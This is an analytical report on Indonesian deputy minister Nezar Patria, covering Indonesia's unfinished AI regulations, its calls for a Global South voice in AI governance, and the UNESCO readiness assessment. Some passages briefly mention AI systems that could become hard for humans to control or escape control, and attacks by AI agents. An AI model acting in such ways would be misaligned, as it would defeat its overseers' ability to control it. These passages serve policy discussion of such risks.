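# Nezar Patria on Indonesia's role in ASEAN, UNESCO and global AI governance

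## Nezar Patria's office and Indonesia's own AI rules

Nezar Patria is Indonesia's first deputy minister of communication and digital affairs, and he leads the drafting of its rules on artificial intelligence (AI). A former journalist, he became deputy minister in 2023 under President Joko Widodo, and President Prabowo Subianto kept him on after taking office in October 2024. That month the ministry changed its name from Kominfo to Kementerian Komunikasi dan Digital, or Komdigi.

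At international meetings, Nezar has argued that developing countries must help write the rules for AI, that a country should measure its readiness before it regulates, and that Indonesia should choose among foreign models and work through ASEAN. How much weight other governments should give these arguments depends partly on what Indonesia has done at home. It has a long-term strategy, a data protection law and a letter advising companies on ethics. As far as public reports up to mid-November 2026 show, it still has no binding national regulation written for AI.

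### What a deputy minister can promise

Komdigi answers to the president. Its minister is Meutya Hafid, and Nezar is one of her two deputies. He can run working groups, steer a draft, announce a target date and state the ministry's policy abroad, but he cannot issue a regulation. The president signs presidential regulations and decides which ones the government will write each year. Decree 38 of 22 December 2025 set the list for 2026 (Presiden Republik Indonesia, 2025). Two of its 46 drafts are about AI, and Komdigi is the "initiator" of both. An initiator reports its progress every quarter to the minister of law, who checks the report and sends an assessment to the president. A statute also needs approval from the House of Representatives (DPR).

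Treaties also need the president's signature, even fairly technical ones. The 2026 list includes regulations to ratify conventions on stolen cultural objects and on serving court papers abroad. Nezar can tell other governments his ministry's position in a speech at a UNESCO session, but the speech creates no legal duty for Indonesia.

Most of what he says also reaches the public second-hand. Komdigi issues a statement in Indonesian, and news outlets run it with their own paraphrase between the quotations. For example, the state news agency took both his words and the photograph in Antara News' *Indonesia urges strict AI risk mitigation in finance, healthcare* (2026) from the ministry. Translation into English can add errors. *AI Presidential Decree Is Expected To Strengthen Regulations* (2025), from the Indonesian news site VOI, calls him deputy minister of "Communication and Trade" and confuses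 a presidential regulation with a presidential decree, which is a different instrument. Another VOI piece, *Nezar Patria*, has him warning against regulating technology in a "reactionary" way when he plainly meant "reactive". The general meaning of such quotations is probably right, but the exact English wording is unreliable. His in-person remarks to reporters, often about deadlines, are the most direct record.

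### Guidance and law

Governments write both voluntary guidance on AI, which companies and states can ignore without breaking the law, and binding law, which regulators or courts can enforce. Of the three foreign texts that come up often in Nezar's speeches and the debate around them, only one is binding law.

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) is a bloc of eleven states that decides by consensus. It endorsed a Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024. Juwita (2025), in *ASEAN expands AI guide to address deepfakes, other risks*, reported an expanded version for generative AI, which produces text and images, in January 2025. The guide's recommendations are voluntary. Nachiappan (2026), in *AI Governance in the Indo-Pacific*, calls this approach "soft law" and links it to the members' uneven capacities.

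UNESCO is the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. Its member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. The Recommendation commits them politically to a set of principles, but no court enforces it.

The EU AI Act of 2024 is binding law throughout the European Union. It sets duties according to how risky a system's use is, and companies that breach it face fines.

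### From strategy to circular

Indonesia's oldest AI instrument is its National AI Strategy 2020–2045, a policy document that sets aims for the years up to the centenary of independence. Ministries can use it for planning, but it does not legally bind companies.

The Personal Data Protection Law, Law 27 of 2022, has far more force because it is a statute. It applies to personal data whatever the technology, so it covers AI systems that collect or process such data. *Translating AI Principles into Practice in Indonesia* (2026), a summary by the policy group Tech for Good Institute of its May 2026 roundtable in Jakarta, describes the law as in effect but dependent on secondary regulations for full implementation.

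In October 2026 the government was still relying on this law and the Law on Electronic Information and Transactions to deal with AI. The laws are an imperfect fit, as Nezar's own examples in the statement that Antara News carried show. He worried about the confidentiality of patients' data, which a data protection law handles well. He also worried about "agentic" AI in banking, meaning systems with authority to act and decide for themselves, where one error could cause heavy losses or wider economic chaos. Such an error need not involve any misuse of personal data.

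Indonesia's first text specifically on AI ethics was a ministerial circular, Circular 9 of 2023. Nezar presented a four-page draft at a press conference that December, which The Star covered in *AI solutions for Asian consumers*. He described it as "an ethical guide that is not legally binding" and that worked at a "normative level". He denied that the government had looked for the weakest measure available. He argued that the technology was moving quickly and that the government wanted to stay open to developments, including the need for binding rules later. According to a research brief from the House, DPR (2026), the circular is an initial guide for everyone concerned, including operators of electronic systems, and its principles include accountability, transparency, fairness, security and respect for human rights.

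Experts who spoke to The Star welcomed the letter as a first step but found gaps in it. Pratama Persadha, who chairs the cybersecurity research centre CISSReC, wanted targets for system providers and for developers who build on other firms' models, as well as advice for the general public. This mattered in practice because Indonesian companies mostly use AI from elsewhere. Ardi Sutedja of the Indonesia Cyber Security Forum complained more broadly that the government still had "a lot to explore" in a country of AI consumers rather than developers. He accepted that regulation was important but asked what kind Indonesia needed.

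### The roadmap and the two presidential regulations

In 2025 Komdigi responded with a white paper on a National AI Roadmap, released for public comment together with a concept for ethics guidelines. In the policy catalogue of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, the entry *White paper on the National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2026) presents the paper as the means of carrying out the 2020 strategy, with priorities for 2025–2029.

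In VOI's *Draft Roadmap And Perpres AI Completed*, Nezar said the ministry's consultations involved about 21 meetings in almost six weeks, some with 300 to 350 people, and seven working groups drawn from ministries and other institutions. Azhar (2025), in *Indonesia's AI conundrum*, lists the uses that the roadmap favours, among them food security, education, healthcare and bureaucratic reform, and a target of 100,000 people with AI skills a year. Nezar also said the president wanted research spending to rise from 0.4 to 1 per cent of GDP. These are intentions set out in a white paper, and ministries don't have to act on it until a regulation backs it.

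In VOI's *Komdigi Prepares Presidential Decree For More Binding AI Regulations*, Nezar justified the two presidential regulations (*Perpres* in Indonesian) by saying that a presidential regulation, unlike a circular, can apply in all institutions.

The decree of December 2025 outlines both regulations. The ethics regulation would cover ethical values, the identification and mitigation of risks, safeguards, the responsibilities of the parties involved, and monitoring. The roadmap regulation would set policy directions, programmes and their funding, and give priority to AI that supports the president's programmes. The decree cites no statute that calls for either draft. Both would rest on the president's general authority, while other items on the list implement an article of a law.

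That makes them binding but not especially strong, because a presidential regulation ranks below both a statute and a government regulation. In Antara News' *Legislative review of draft AI regulation likely by Aug*, an official recalled that Indonesia's child-protection rules for online services began as a draft presidential regulation. After consultations at the presidential level, the government raised them to a government regulation to give them stronger standing and wider coverage. The official thought the AI rules might be raised too, but the later drafts were still for a presidential regulation.

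The roadmap would also do little to restrain companies. Widianto (2026), in *Indonesia plans to embed AI in key programs*, described it as a plan for ministries and regional governments to adopt AI from 2026 to 2029, including in the country's $15 billion free-meal programme. Any duties for business would have to come mainly from the ethics text. Juwita (2026), in *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch*, reported that the two drafts set "broad principles" while seeking investment in talent and infrastructure. If so, much would still depend on later rules for particular sectors.

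### Promised dates and what happened

On 14 January 2025, Meutya Hafid promised that the government would finish drafting an AI regulation within three months, by mid-April, under Nezar's lead. But according to *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs announced completion of drafting* (2026), an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital rules, the ministry announced on 16 July 2025 that it planned to draft a presidential regulation.

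Between those dates Nezar addressed ministers at a UNESCO session. VOI's *Komdigi Invites Collaboration Between Countries In Global AI Governance Regulations*, which drew on the ministry's release of 25 June, reports that Indonesia would issue AI regulations "in the near future". That phrase is not part of a direct quotation, so the wording may be the ministry's or the reporter's. The direct quotation makes a stronger claim, that Indonesia "has integrated" UNESCO's principles into "real policies and governance". At that point Indonesia's AI-specific policies were the strategy and the circular, neither of which was enforceable.

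By July the roadmap also looked late. "Actually, it's not delayed, it's still on schedule," Nezar told reporters on 21 July, according to VOI's *Komdigi Calls To Conduct Public Test Roadmap AI In August*, explaining that the July deadline had been for discussions with stakeholders. On 7 August he hoped to complete both the roadmap and the regulation by the end of September. Three weeks later the ministry had extended the consultation on the white paper, but he kept the September date for the draft regulation. By the time of Antara News' *Indonesia's AI regulation set for harmonization in late September* (2025), the end of September had become the target only for starting harmonisation, in which officials check a draft for conflicts and overlaps with other regulations.

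State radio service RRI's *Indonesia Moves Toward National AI Regulation* (2026) gave a new target of "early 2026". Accounts of the following months differ slightly. The Tech for Good Institute described the draft as under review at the presidential level in May, but VOI's *Still Lagging, Wamenkomdigi Nezar Reveals Indonesia's Challenge to Become AI Leader* (2026) reported from an event on 11 June that the government was still working on it. Nezar's minister stressed the urgency of specific AI rules the same day, according to Antara News' *Minister highlights urgency of specific AI laws for Indonesia* (2026).

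By late June Komdigi had submitted both drafts to the State Secretariat, which handles the president's documents. MLex's *Indonesia to pursue AI law after presidential regulation lays groundwork* (2026) reports that Nezar announced on 28 July that ministries had finished reviewing the text, that it awaited presidential approval, and that a comprehensive AI law would follow.

No report of a signature had appeared by mid-November 2026. According to the latest direct statement on the drafts, made on 30 October, Indonesia "is formulating" a roadmap and ethics guidelines. That wording is odd for texts that were supposedly finished in July. Antara may have worded it loosely, or the drafts may have gone back for changes. Both are probably still unsigned at the start of December 2026, though they could have been signed in the last weeks of November. The president's list runs for one year, so if the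 drafts are not signed by the end of December, they will presumably need a place on the next one.

Nezar controlled only part of this process. Meutya originally promised a draft, and one existed by August 2025, about four months late. Consultation and checks by other ministries took up the following year. He could hurry these but not control them, and since July the decision has been the president's. In October he argued for patience, saying he wanted to "map out these developments comprehensively first" so that regulation would not become too burdensome. That is a reasonable argument for taking three years over a law, but a poor explanation for missing a series of dates that he mostly set himself. It is also hard to reconcile with his announcement three months earlier that the text was ready to sign.

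Some critics think the planned regulations will not be enough. The Jakarta Post's *Safeguarding Indonesia's AI future* (2026), a September editorial, called reliance on executive orders and decrees alone "fundamentally insufficient" for such a consequential technology. In May, however, participants in the Jakarta roundtable had expected more from clear, coordinated rules than from further legislation, noting that Indonesia had already produced plenty of new rules in recent years. CNN Indonesia's *Antisipasi Serangan Agen AI, Komdigi Siapkan Regulasi* (2026) reported on 12 November that Komdigi was preparing another regulation, this one against attacks by AI agents.

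Putra (2026), in *Komisi I DPR Usulkan RUU Kecerdasan Artifisial Masuk Prolegnas 2027*, reported on 17 November that the House's Commission I had proposed an AI bill for the 2027 legislative programme. The commission's deputy chair, Dave Laksono, complained that Indonesia had no such law, while Malaysia and Singapore had detailed rules and Europe and the United States had gone further still. He overstated how far the United States had gone, since Azhar had noted a year earlier that the government's priority there was to remove regulatory barriers. The commission is still busy with bills on cybersecurity and broadcasting, and it left the House's legislation body to decide how urgent the AI bill is. That body's chair, Bob Hasan, said the main condition for early treatment was an academic paper, the background study that accompanies a bill. Without it, the AI bill goes on the medium-term list.

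## A seat for developing countries in global AI talks

Nezar has argued since 2023 that developing countries need a bigger part in international talks on AI. His reported speeches don't spell out every step, but his reasoning seems to be that a few rich states are writing the rules with their own companies, regulators and budgets in mind. Those rules would fit badly in countries with less computing power and fewer people able to check an AI system. They also wouldn't bind those countries, because a state has no legal duty to follow an agreement it never joined.

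Schoemaker (2026) makes a stronger version of the point about fit in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*. He argues that standards carry the assumptions of the people who write them, and that everyone else pays to adapt. Early advantages also compound, so the winning standard may simply be the first one. If an international safety test checked chatbots only in English and a few other big languages, Indonesia would learn little from it about how a chatbot behaves in Javanese and would have to pay for the missing tests. Schoemaker works at a research centre of the United Nations University and wants the UN to have a strong role, so he is not a neutral judge of where the talks should happen, but his point about costs applies wherever they are held.

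### What he asked for

In November 2023 Nezar led Indonesia's delegation to the AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park to discuss the most advanced AI models. ANTARA reported three recommendations. First, governments should support AI in developing countries by urging global companies to work with local ones, narrowing the digital divide and helping to transfer technology. Second, more countries should attend the summit, which he expected if it became a global platform like UN or G20 meetings. Third, governments should respect differences in countries' roles, capacity and outlook, so that each could develop and manage AI within its means.

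He also wanted "all countries" to take part in discussing the summit's communiqués. A delegation that sees a text only after others have settled it can do little more than sign or refuse. In a separate statement during the summit, reported by ANTARA (2023), he asked for a global platform for regular discussion of how AI was developing and how people were using it.

Indonesia already had a seat at these talks. *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (Cuéllar, 2023) counts it among the 28 governments that joined the summit's commitment on the safety of advanced models. Nezar was asking for seats for other developing countries and for a wider say in the wording.

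His proposals at UNESCO's Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, in Bangkok in June 2025, were more specific. ANTARA listed three "collective steps". A platform of governments and other interested groups would harmonise ethical standards and AI policies. Developing countries would share more knowledge with one another, which diplomats call South-South cooperation. Every cross-border AI project would go through an ethical impact assessment, a structured check of whom a system might harm and how to prevent it. At another session, he presented the findings of UNESCO's readiness assessment of Indonesia, according to ANTARA's *Indonesia shares AI-RAM insights at UNESCO Global Forum*.

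The impact assessments are the most concrete of these ideas, since they would put a duty on particular projects. They would also need trained people, and Nezar does not appear to have said how the countries with the fewest specialists would carry them out.

A month later, Nezar Patria said in a statement carried by ANTARA that Indonesia was ready to lead a dialogue on regional AI rules among Global South countries (the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America), and that UNESCO had asked it to take a leading role. He announced a bid to host UNESCO's 2026 forum, where he planned to propose a Global South meeting on AI sovereignty and journalism. Journalism suited both his background as a journalist and the people he had been meeting, who came from media organisations in Brazil and South Africa and from an international fund for public interest media.

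"We need more than political statements," he said, and suggested a secretariat or permanent forum to speak for the group. Permanent staff can draft texts, track promises and brief small delegations between meetings. Rich countries already have such staff at the OECD.

In the same statement he said, "To date, we have no permanent regulation on AI." He called this an opportunity for the Global South to form a joint position. It is unclear whether "we" meant Indonesia or developing countries generally. Countries without AI laws can agree on common ones more easily than countries that would have to rewrite theirs. But a government that hasn't finished its own regulation has little experience to offer the others and no text for them to copy.

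At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Nezar appeared on a panel alongside Togo and Egypt and rated AI's global impact "six out of ten", according to ANTARA (2026). The rating means little without a scale. RRI's *Indonesia Joins Global South, Pushes AI as a Public Good* (2026) summarizes his point as being that the impact is significant but unevenly distributed. Nezar called for "meaningful access" beyond infrastructure. The description of Indonesia as a "bridge country" in reports of the summit is the ministry's wording, not a quotation from him.

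Much of this is the standard position of Indonesia and its allies. According to ANTARA, his minister, Meutya Hafid, had told a meeting in Paris in February 2025 that AI policy must take account of developing nations' realities. The Group of 77 (2026), a UN negotiating bloc of developing countries that includes Indonesia, has also asked for technology transfer and South-South cooperation. Other governments can therefore assume that Indonesia would keep making his main requests under a different deputy minister. The interest in journalism looks more like his own.

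### How his account of risk changed

At the Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto in October 2023, Nezar gave privacy breaches and misuse of intellectual property as examples of AI's risks, according to Razak in *Ministry of Communication and Informatics admits need of more comprehensive regulation*. Three weeks later in Britain, he listed deepfakes, phishing, copyright, job losses and data privacy, and also mentioned incorrect algorithms and human bias. He asked developers and users to plan ahead, and asked users to have good intentions.

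Most of these are familiar harms that AI makes easier or cheaper, and national laws on fraud, privacy and employment already cover some of them. Other delegates at the summit had a different worry. Cuéllar reports that one, from the private sector, warned that systems emerging between 2025 and 2030 might behave in ways humans would find difficult to control.

Nezar's statement of 26 May 2026 covered more ground. He was responding to the International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 100 experts compiled with the support of over 30 countries, including Indonesia. ANTARA's account adds disinformation and the concentration of technological power to the list of concerns. Safety, Nezar argued, had to be a core part of AI development and no longer a secondary issue. He wanted ethics, transparency and accountability at every stage, and controls on AI to protect society and democracy. "No single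 country can address it alone," he said. (The English version switches between AI "safety" and AI "security", perhaps because the Indonesian word *keamanan* can mean either.)

Nezar had moved only part of the way towards the concerns of the 2023 summit, and most of what he added was about power and politics. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) mentions biosecurity among the risks that the safety report shares with a newer UN report. ANTARA's account of Nezar's statement does not mention biological weapons or systems that escape control, although he had spoken about human control that March.

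That emphasis was even stronger by November 2026. *Wamen Nezar* (Prayoga, 2026) reports Nezar's warning that dependence on a handful of global companies could lead to "vendor lock-in", where a customer cannot easily change supplier, and even a "kill switch", which would let someone abroad turn a service off. According to CNN Indonesia, in the same week he also responded to the danger of cyberattacks by AI agents, which Komdigi was working on with BSSN, the national cyber agency.

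Worry about a kill switch is reasonable. In 2026 the American government delayed the release of Fable 5, a model from the US company Anthropic. Tanner and colleagues summarise a July discussion in which participants said that many countries in a US-led technology partnership now wanted reassurance about their access to American models.

These newer concerns give Nezar a better argument for a seat than his 2023 list did. Indonesia can pass a law against deepfakes on its own, but it can do much less alone about a foreign government that cuts off access to a model or a foreign developer that releases one without proper testing.

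### The case for smaller talks

Small groups of capable states can agree faster. By the end of the two-day summit in 2023, Cuéllar writes, 28 governments, including those of the United States and China, had backed a joint commitment, Britain and the United States had each announced an AI safety institute, and there was support for a scientific report on AI safety under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Cuéllar heads the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank whose staff helped with the summit, so he has an interest in praising it. But the report did appear, and Nezar, who had thought the summit too narrow, cited it in May 2026 in his most serious statement on AI safety.

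The most advanced models also come from very few countries. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which Tanner and colleagues describe, found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. An agreement between those two governments would therefore cover most of the computing power available to train such models, while an agreement among all other countries would cover about a tenth.

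Including more countries also changes the agenda. In consultations before the UN's Geneva meeting in July 2026, governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Delegates at Bletchley Park had a similar disagreement, with some wanting to focus on catastrophic risks and others on bias, disinformation or technology transfer. Limits on dangerous models could be delayed for years if they have to wait for a deal on technology transfer.

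Some of these arguments have good replies. Few countries build the most advanced models, but deepfakes and cyberattacks affect every country. Small groups also haven't done especially well lately. When the leaders of the G7, a club of rich democracies, met in France in June 2026, their texts left out the G7's own reporting scheme for AI developers, the Hiroshima AI Process. On child safety, they moved towards common rules "among advanced economies", as Tanner and colleagues put it, which is the pattern that Schoemaker and Nezar worry about. France did invite India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt as partners, but invited governments have less say than members.

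Participants in the July discussion also doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific issues. They were probably right, but the same obstacle would stop a small group that needed both countries.

How many countries should join the talks depends on what the talks are for. Limits on training and releasing the most advanced models need the consent of the few governments that host the developers, and adding another 160 delegations would make the talks more legitimate but slower. Countries without computing power should take part in talks about how to help them and about rules for AI in their hospitals and banks. Nezar therefore has good reason to ask for technology transfer and respect for differences in capacity. Opening every safety summit to all countries is harder to defend, but his complaint about drafting is fair, because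 governments expected to sign a text should see it early.

Regional collaboration is a middle course. Schoemaker recommends it in The Global's *The Politics of Inevitability* (2026), arguing that competing American, Chinese and UN models are narrowing the choices of states with limited capacity.

### What became of the requests

UNESCO chose Saudi Arabia, not Indonesia, to host the forum, according to UNA's *UNESCO selects Saudi Arabia to host the most important* (2026), and the event opened in Riyadh on 15 September. Speakers there made points similar to Nezar's. Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026) reports that a UNESCO official called for equitable participation and that the head of the Saudi AI authority wanted common principles with policies tailored to each country. No report has appeared of the Global South meeting Nezar had hoped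 to hold there.

The secretariat he suggested does not seem to exist either. The nearest thing to it is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in 2025 and 29 countries founded in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) describes a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out, and says membership has grown to 37, mostly in Asia, Africa and Latin America. Indonesia is a founding member. Its coordinating minister for economic affairs, Airlangga Hartarto, signed the agreement on the president's orders, ANTARA reported.

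On paper, WAICO is much of what Nezar called for in July 2025, a permanent body with staff and a majority of developing countries. But its headquarters are in China, and SESEC leaves open whether members will end up adopting Chinese-led standards. If they do, they will still be following rules that others wrote. Participants in the July discussion saw WAICO as largely for show, with no clear commitments and few African participants. The last point is hard to reconcile with SESEC's list, in which 13 of the 37 members are African.

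The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance comes closest to the regular, global platform Nezar asked for in 2023. It is open to every member state, and 163 countries sent delegations to its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Indonesian reports put the number at 108, perhaps because they counted something narrower. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) calls it the first dedicated meeting of all UN members on the subject. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched* says the terms of reference provide for yearly meetings on topics including gaps in capacity.

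There is no evidence that he brought it about. Cuéllar notes that the UN had appointed an expert panel on AI governance by the time of the 2023 summit, so the process was already under way when Nezar spoke. Kao (2026) recalls in *Remarks by H.E. Dr. Kao Kim Hourn, Secretary-General of ASEAN* that the panel's final report came out in 2024. Member states promised the Dialogue that year in the Global Digital Compact, a UN framework for cooperation on digital policy, and the General Assembly settled the details in August 2025.

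Meutya, rather than Nezar, spoke for Indonesia in Geneva. ANTARA reported that she rejected forced uniformity and asked for interoperable rules, meaning national rules that differ but are compatible enough that a company meeting one set can meet another at little extra cost. She also wanted help with training, cloud computing, finance and models in local languages, according to Nik Wil in *Indonesia Proposes Global Coalition To Safeguard Children In AI Governance*. She proposed harmonising child-protection rules across borders, much as Nezar had proposed harmonising ethical standards in Bangkok. Harmonised rules are the same as interoperable rules only if "harmonise" means making rules compatible rather than identical, and neither Meutya nor Nezar seems to have made that clear.

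The co-chairs, diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia, included several of Nezar's themes in their summary. According to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the summary favours "inclusive and interoperable approaches" and describes access to relevant technologies as essential. It does not commit any government to pay for that access, so his request for technology transfer has made the least progress.

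The Dialogue only partly addressed his complaint about communiqués. The organisers held six months of consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions, which let many more people contribute than in 2023. But the co-chairs wrote a summary instead of governments agreeing on a text. The United States took part at working level, and its speaker emphasised adoption and economic growth.

Some participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise saw the Geneva session as the first real opportunity for Global South governments to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract. Participants also pointed out that the Dialogue is meant to meet yearly, but its mandate currently covers only one more session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Global Digital Compact is due for review the same year, and Schoemaker warns that a little-noticed procedural decision about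 the review's scope could largely settle the UN's future role in AI.

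## Measuring readiness first: the UNESCO assessment of Indonesia

Nezar also argues that a country should assess its readiness for AI before it writes binding rules, and he offers Indonesia as an example. In 2024 his ministry and UNESCO worked through the Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM), which uses a long questionnaire and consultations to assess how prepared a country is to apply UNESCO's Recommendation on AI ethics.

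There is a sensible case for measuring readiness first, because an AI law needs regulators who can inspect a system and courts that can handle complaints about it. In its guidance for the *Readiness Assessment Methodology* questionnaire (2023), UNESCO points out that a country's difficulties may come from a lack of resources, a lack of capacity or politics, and that each may need a different response. Suppose a hospital's diagnostic software works badly for one ethnic group and nobody reports it. A legal duty to report would help if the doctors know and keep quiet. But if nobody there can detect the problem, the duty would mostly produce paperwork, and the money would be better spent on training.

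### How the assessment works

An independent consultant or research organisation carries out the assessment, with help from a national team of officials, academics, civil society groups and companies. UNESCO first seeks high-level political support so that ministries will share their data. It then trains the team, which agrees on a work plan and completes a questionnaire. Many of the numbers come from public data sets that UNESCO names in the questionnaire. Near the end, the team presents a draft to a wider group at a workshop. The final report describes the country's readiness and includes a roadmap of suggested changes.

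The questions cover five dimensions:

| Dimension | Example of what UNESCO wants to know |
|---|---|
| Legal | Whether regulators or courts can demand information on how an AI system works |
| Social and cultural | Whether there is enough online material to train AI in indigenous languages |
| Economic | Whether companies mostly buy AI services at home or import them |
| Scientific and educational | How many people have AI-related doctorates, relative to population |
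| Technical | How far away the nearest data centre is |

Some answers are single numbers, while others require judgement. For example, if a country has a national AI strategy, the team also reports whether the strategy has a budget and whether anyone has checked that it works.

The assessment has no pass mark, and UNESCO writes that its aim is "not to rank countries against each other". In a later document, UNESCO calls the method a "diagnostic tool" and a first step towards building capacity. People still read the results as marks. For example, the Dutch research organisation TNO Vector announced its own country's assessment under the headline *The Netherlands scores well on UNESCO recommendation for ethical use of AI*.

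UNESCO's method treats regulation as part of readiness, which is awkward for the idea of measuring before regulating. UNESCO asks whether a country has enacted AI regulation, binding or voluntary, and, if not, why. A government that put off its AI law until it had a good assessment would be delaying part of what UNESCO assesses. In the foreword, Gabriela Ramos, then a senior UNESCO official, wrote that the Recommendation rests on the belief that self-regulation is insufficient.

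### The Indonesian exercise

UNESCO launched the assessment in Jakarta on 27 May 2024, according to Rumah Pemilu's *Unesco Launches Instrument for Assessment of a Country's AI Readiness*. In VOI's *Accelerate AI Ethics Adoption, Kominfo And UNESCO Launch AI RAM In Indonesia*, Nezar accurately described its purpose as helping countries see "their readiness to adopt globally established ethical standards". Some Indonesian news reports described it more broadly, as an assessment of readiness to use AI.

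Damazo-Santos (2024), in *Indonesia launches fast-tracked Unesco assessment of AI readiness*, reported that the assessment usually takes six months and that Indonesia wanted to finish by September. Nezar had told ANTARA to expect a result around the end of June or early July. He received the report on 4 October, a little over four months after the launch, and UNESCO published it in February 2025.

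According to UNESCO (2024), more than 500 people took part across five regions, "from Aceh to Bali". Nezar later listed workshops in Jakarta, Aceh, Balikpapan and Makassar, so Bali was presumably the fifth. None were in Maluku or Papua, in the far east of the country. The participants came from government, universities, civil society and business, and their views are not a reliable guide to what Indonesians in general think.

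Participants, especially those in rural areas, worried about losing jobs to AI, while those in cities talked more about using it responsibly. UNESCO also found little awareness that AI can reinforce bias and discrimination, despite Indonesia's many ethnic groups. AI research had less funding than in neighbouring countries. Nezar was more hopeful about employment when he accepted the report, speaking of job opportunities in transport, education and health, according to InfoKomputer's *Hasil penilaian AI UNESCO dorong Indonesia kembangkan SDM digital* (2024).

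*RI on course for ethical AI despite capacity gaps, UNESCO says* (Tasyarani, 2025) gives more figures from the report. For every 100 men who use the internet, about 84 women do. About 12 per cent of women graduates studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, compared with 27 per cent of men. Both figures are worse than in other Southeast Asian countries. Indonesia needs 9 million more technology workers by 2030.

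The government could have found both gender figures without an assessment, since UNESCO's questionnaire takes them from existing international data sets. The workshops were more useful, because no data set would have shown that villagers and city residents worry about different things.

The ministry under assessment was also UNESCO's partner in the work. UNESCO needs governments to volunteer, which gives it a reason to be polite. Irakli Khodeli, who heads its AI ethics unit, told Tasyarani that the Indonesian authorities had been "very serious in their engagement". But the report still included unflattering findings on bias and research funding.

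### First to finish

Nezar has often mentioned that Indonesia was the first country in Southeast Asia to complete the assessment. He said the report could guide other countries in the region, according to InfoKomputer's *Jadi pertama di ASEAN Indonesia selesaikan penilaian kesiapan AI*. Antara's *Indonesia showcases readiness for AI at global summit in Paris* reported that, after the Paris AI summit in February 2025, he said several governments, including some in ASEAN, had asked to hear about Indonesia's experience.

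There is no reason to doubt this, and the advice may have saved other governments some trouble. But the Dutch researchers also received enquiries from abroad after their assessment. Governments ask those who have finished a questionnaire how they did it, and the answers can be useful whether or not the country governs AI well.

At an event in Jakarta in June 2026, Nezar said Indonesia was "still in the category of Laggards in terms of AI skills readiness", according to VOI. He was citing the *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. UNCTAD groups countries by their capacity to adopt and develop AI. "Leaders" are strong in both and "laggards" are weak in both. "Creators" are better at developing AI than adopting it, while "practitioners" are better at adopting it.

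UNCTAD does this separately for infrastructure, data and skills, using world averages as the dividing lines. For skills, it measures adoption by the share of working-age people with an advanced degree, and development by the share who are developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. These are rough measures, since many people with degrees know nothing about AI. Shares also don't reflect a country's size. Indonesia had 2.8 million GitHub developers in 2023, the eighth-largest number in the world and 31 per cent more than a year earlier. "Laggard" fairly describes the average Indonesian worker's position, but it does not show whether the country could find a few hundred specialists to staff a regulator.

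Indonesia, the first ASEAN country to finish UNESCO's assessment, ranks 76th of 170 economies in UNCTAD's broader index of readiness for new technologies. It is sixth in ASEAN, behind Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, the Philippines and Vietnam. Indonesia ranks 109th for skills but 49th for research. UNCTAD counts publications and patents without adjusting for population, which favours large countries, so the research rank does not contradict UNESCO's finding about money.

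The assessment was still worth doing, since a country with large gaps has more reason to look for them, and Indonesia showed some openness in letting UNESCO publish the results. But given those gaps, finishing it first is poor evidence of leadership in AI governance.

Nezar's answer to the skills problem was a "5A" plan: availability, affordability, awareness, ability and agency. The five terms come from the same UNCTAD report, though VOI presented the plan as an approach the government was preparing. AI has to be available through stable infrastructure and cheap enough for most people to use. People have to know what it can do and where it fails, and be able to use or develop it. Agency is people's power to direct AI towards their own needs.

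UNCTAD describes the five elements as a combination. Nezar turned them into stages, with access and cost first and ability and agency last. Some order makes sense, because people cannot practise using services they cannot afford. But early in a project, a ministry chooses where to keep its data and whose software to build on, and these choices are expensive to reverse. If the ministry leaves agency until the last stage, foreign suppliers may already have made many of these choices for it.

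### The missing question of sovereignty

Nezar had made a similar point in Bangkok a year earlier. He praised the assessment, then said the most important next step was to add an evaluation of "our readiness for digital technology sovereignty", according to Antara (2025). Digital sovereignty is a state's ability to make its own decisions about its data, computing power and technology. According to the news agency's summary of his remarks, the UNESCO method focuses heavily on adopting technology.

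He was partly right. UNESCO does ask about imported AI services, local languages and cloud computing policy, but it counts a country's data centres without asking who owns them. UNCTAD notes that Microsoft announced a $1.7 billion investment in cloud and AI infrastructure in Indonesia in 2024. New data centres like these would improve Indonesia's answers on infrastructure but could also make it more dependent on one American company. UNESCO also does not ask how long a bank or hospital could keep working if a foreign supplier used the "kill switch" that Nezar now worries about.

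Nezar does not seem to have said what his own assessment would measure. This matters because "sovereignty" can refer to a hospital's ability to change suppliers, but governments also use the word to justify protecting favoured local firms or tightening control over what people read. UNESCO's questionnaire covers freedom of information, due process and whether the public knows when the state uses AI to make decisions about them. A sovereignty assessment without such questions would show how much control the state had, but not how well the state used it.

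### What followed from the recommendations

UNESCO made recommendations on regulation, institutions and capacity. It wanted new rules to build on the 2023 circular and keep up with international standards. The two presidential regulations, apparently still unsigned, were meant to do much of this. The assessment cannot explain the delay, because UNESCO advised the government to regulate, the assessment took four months, and the government has had the results for more than two years.

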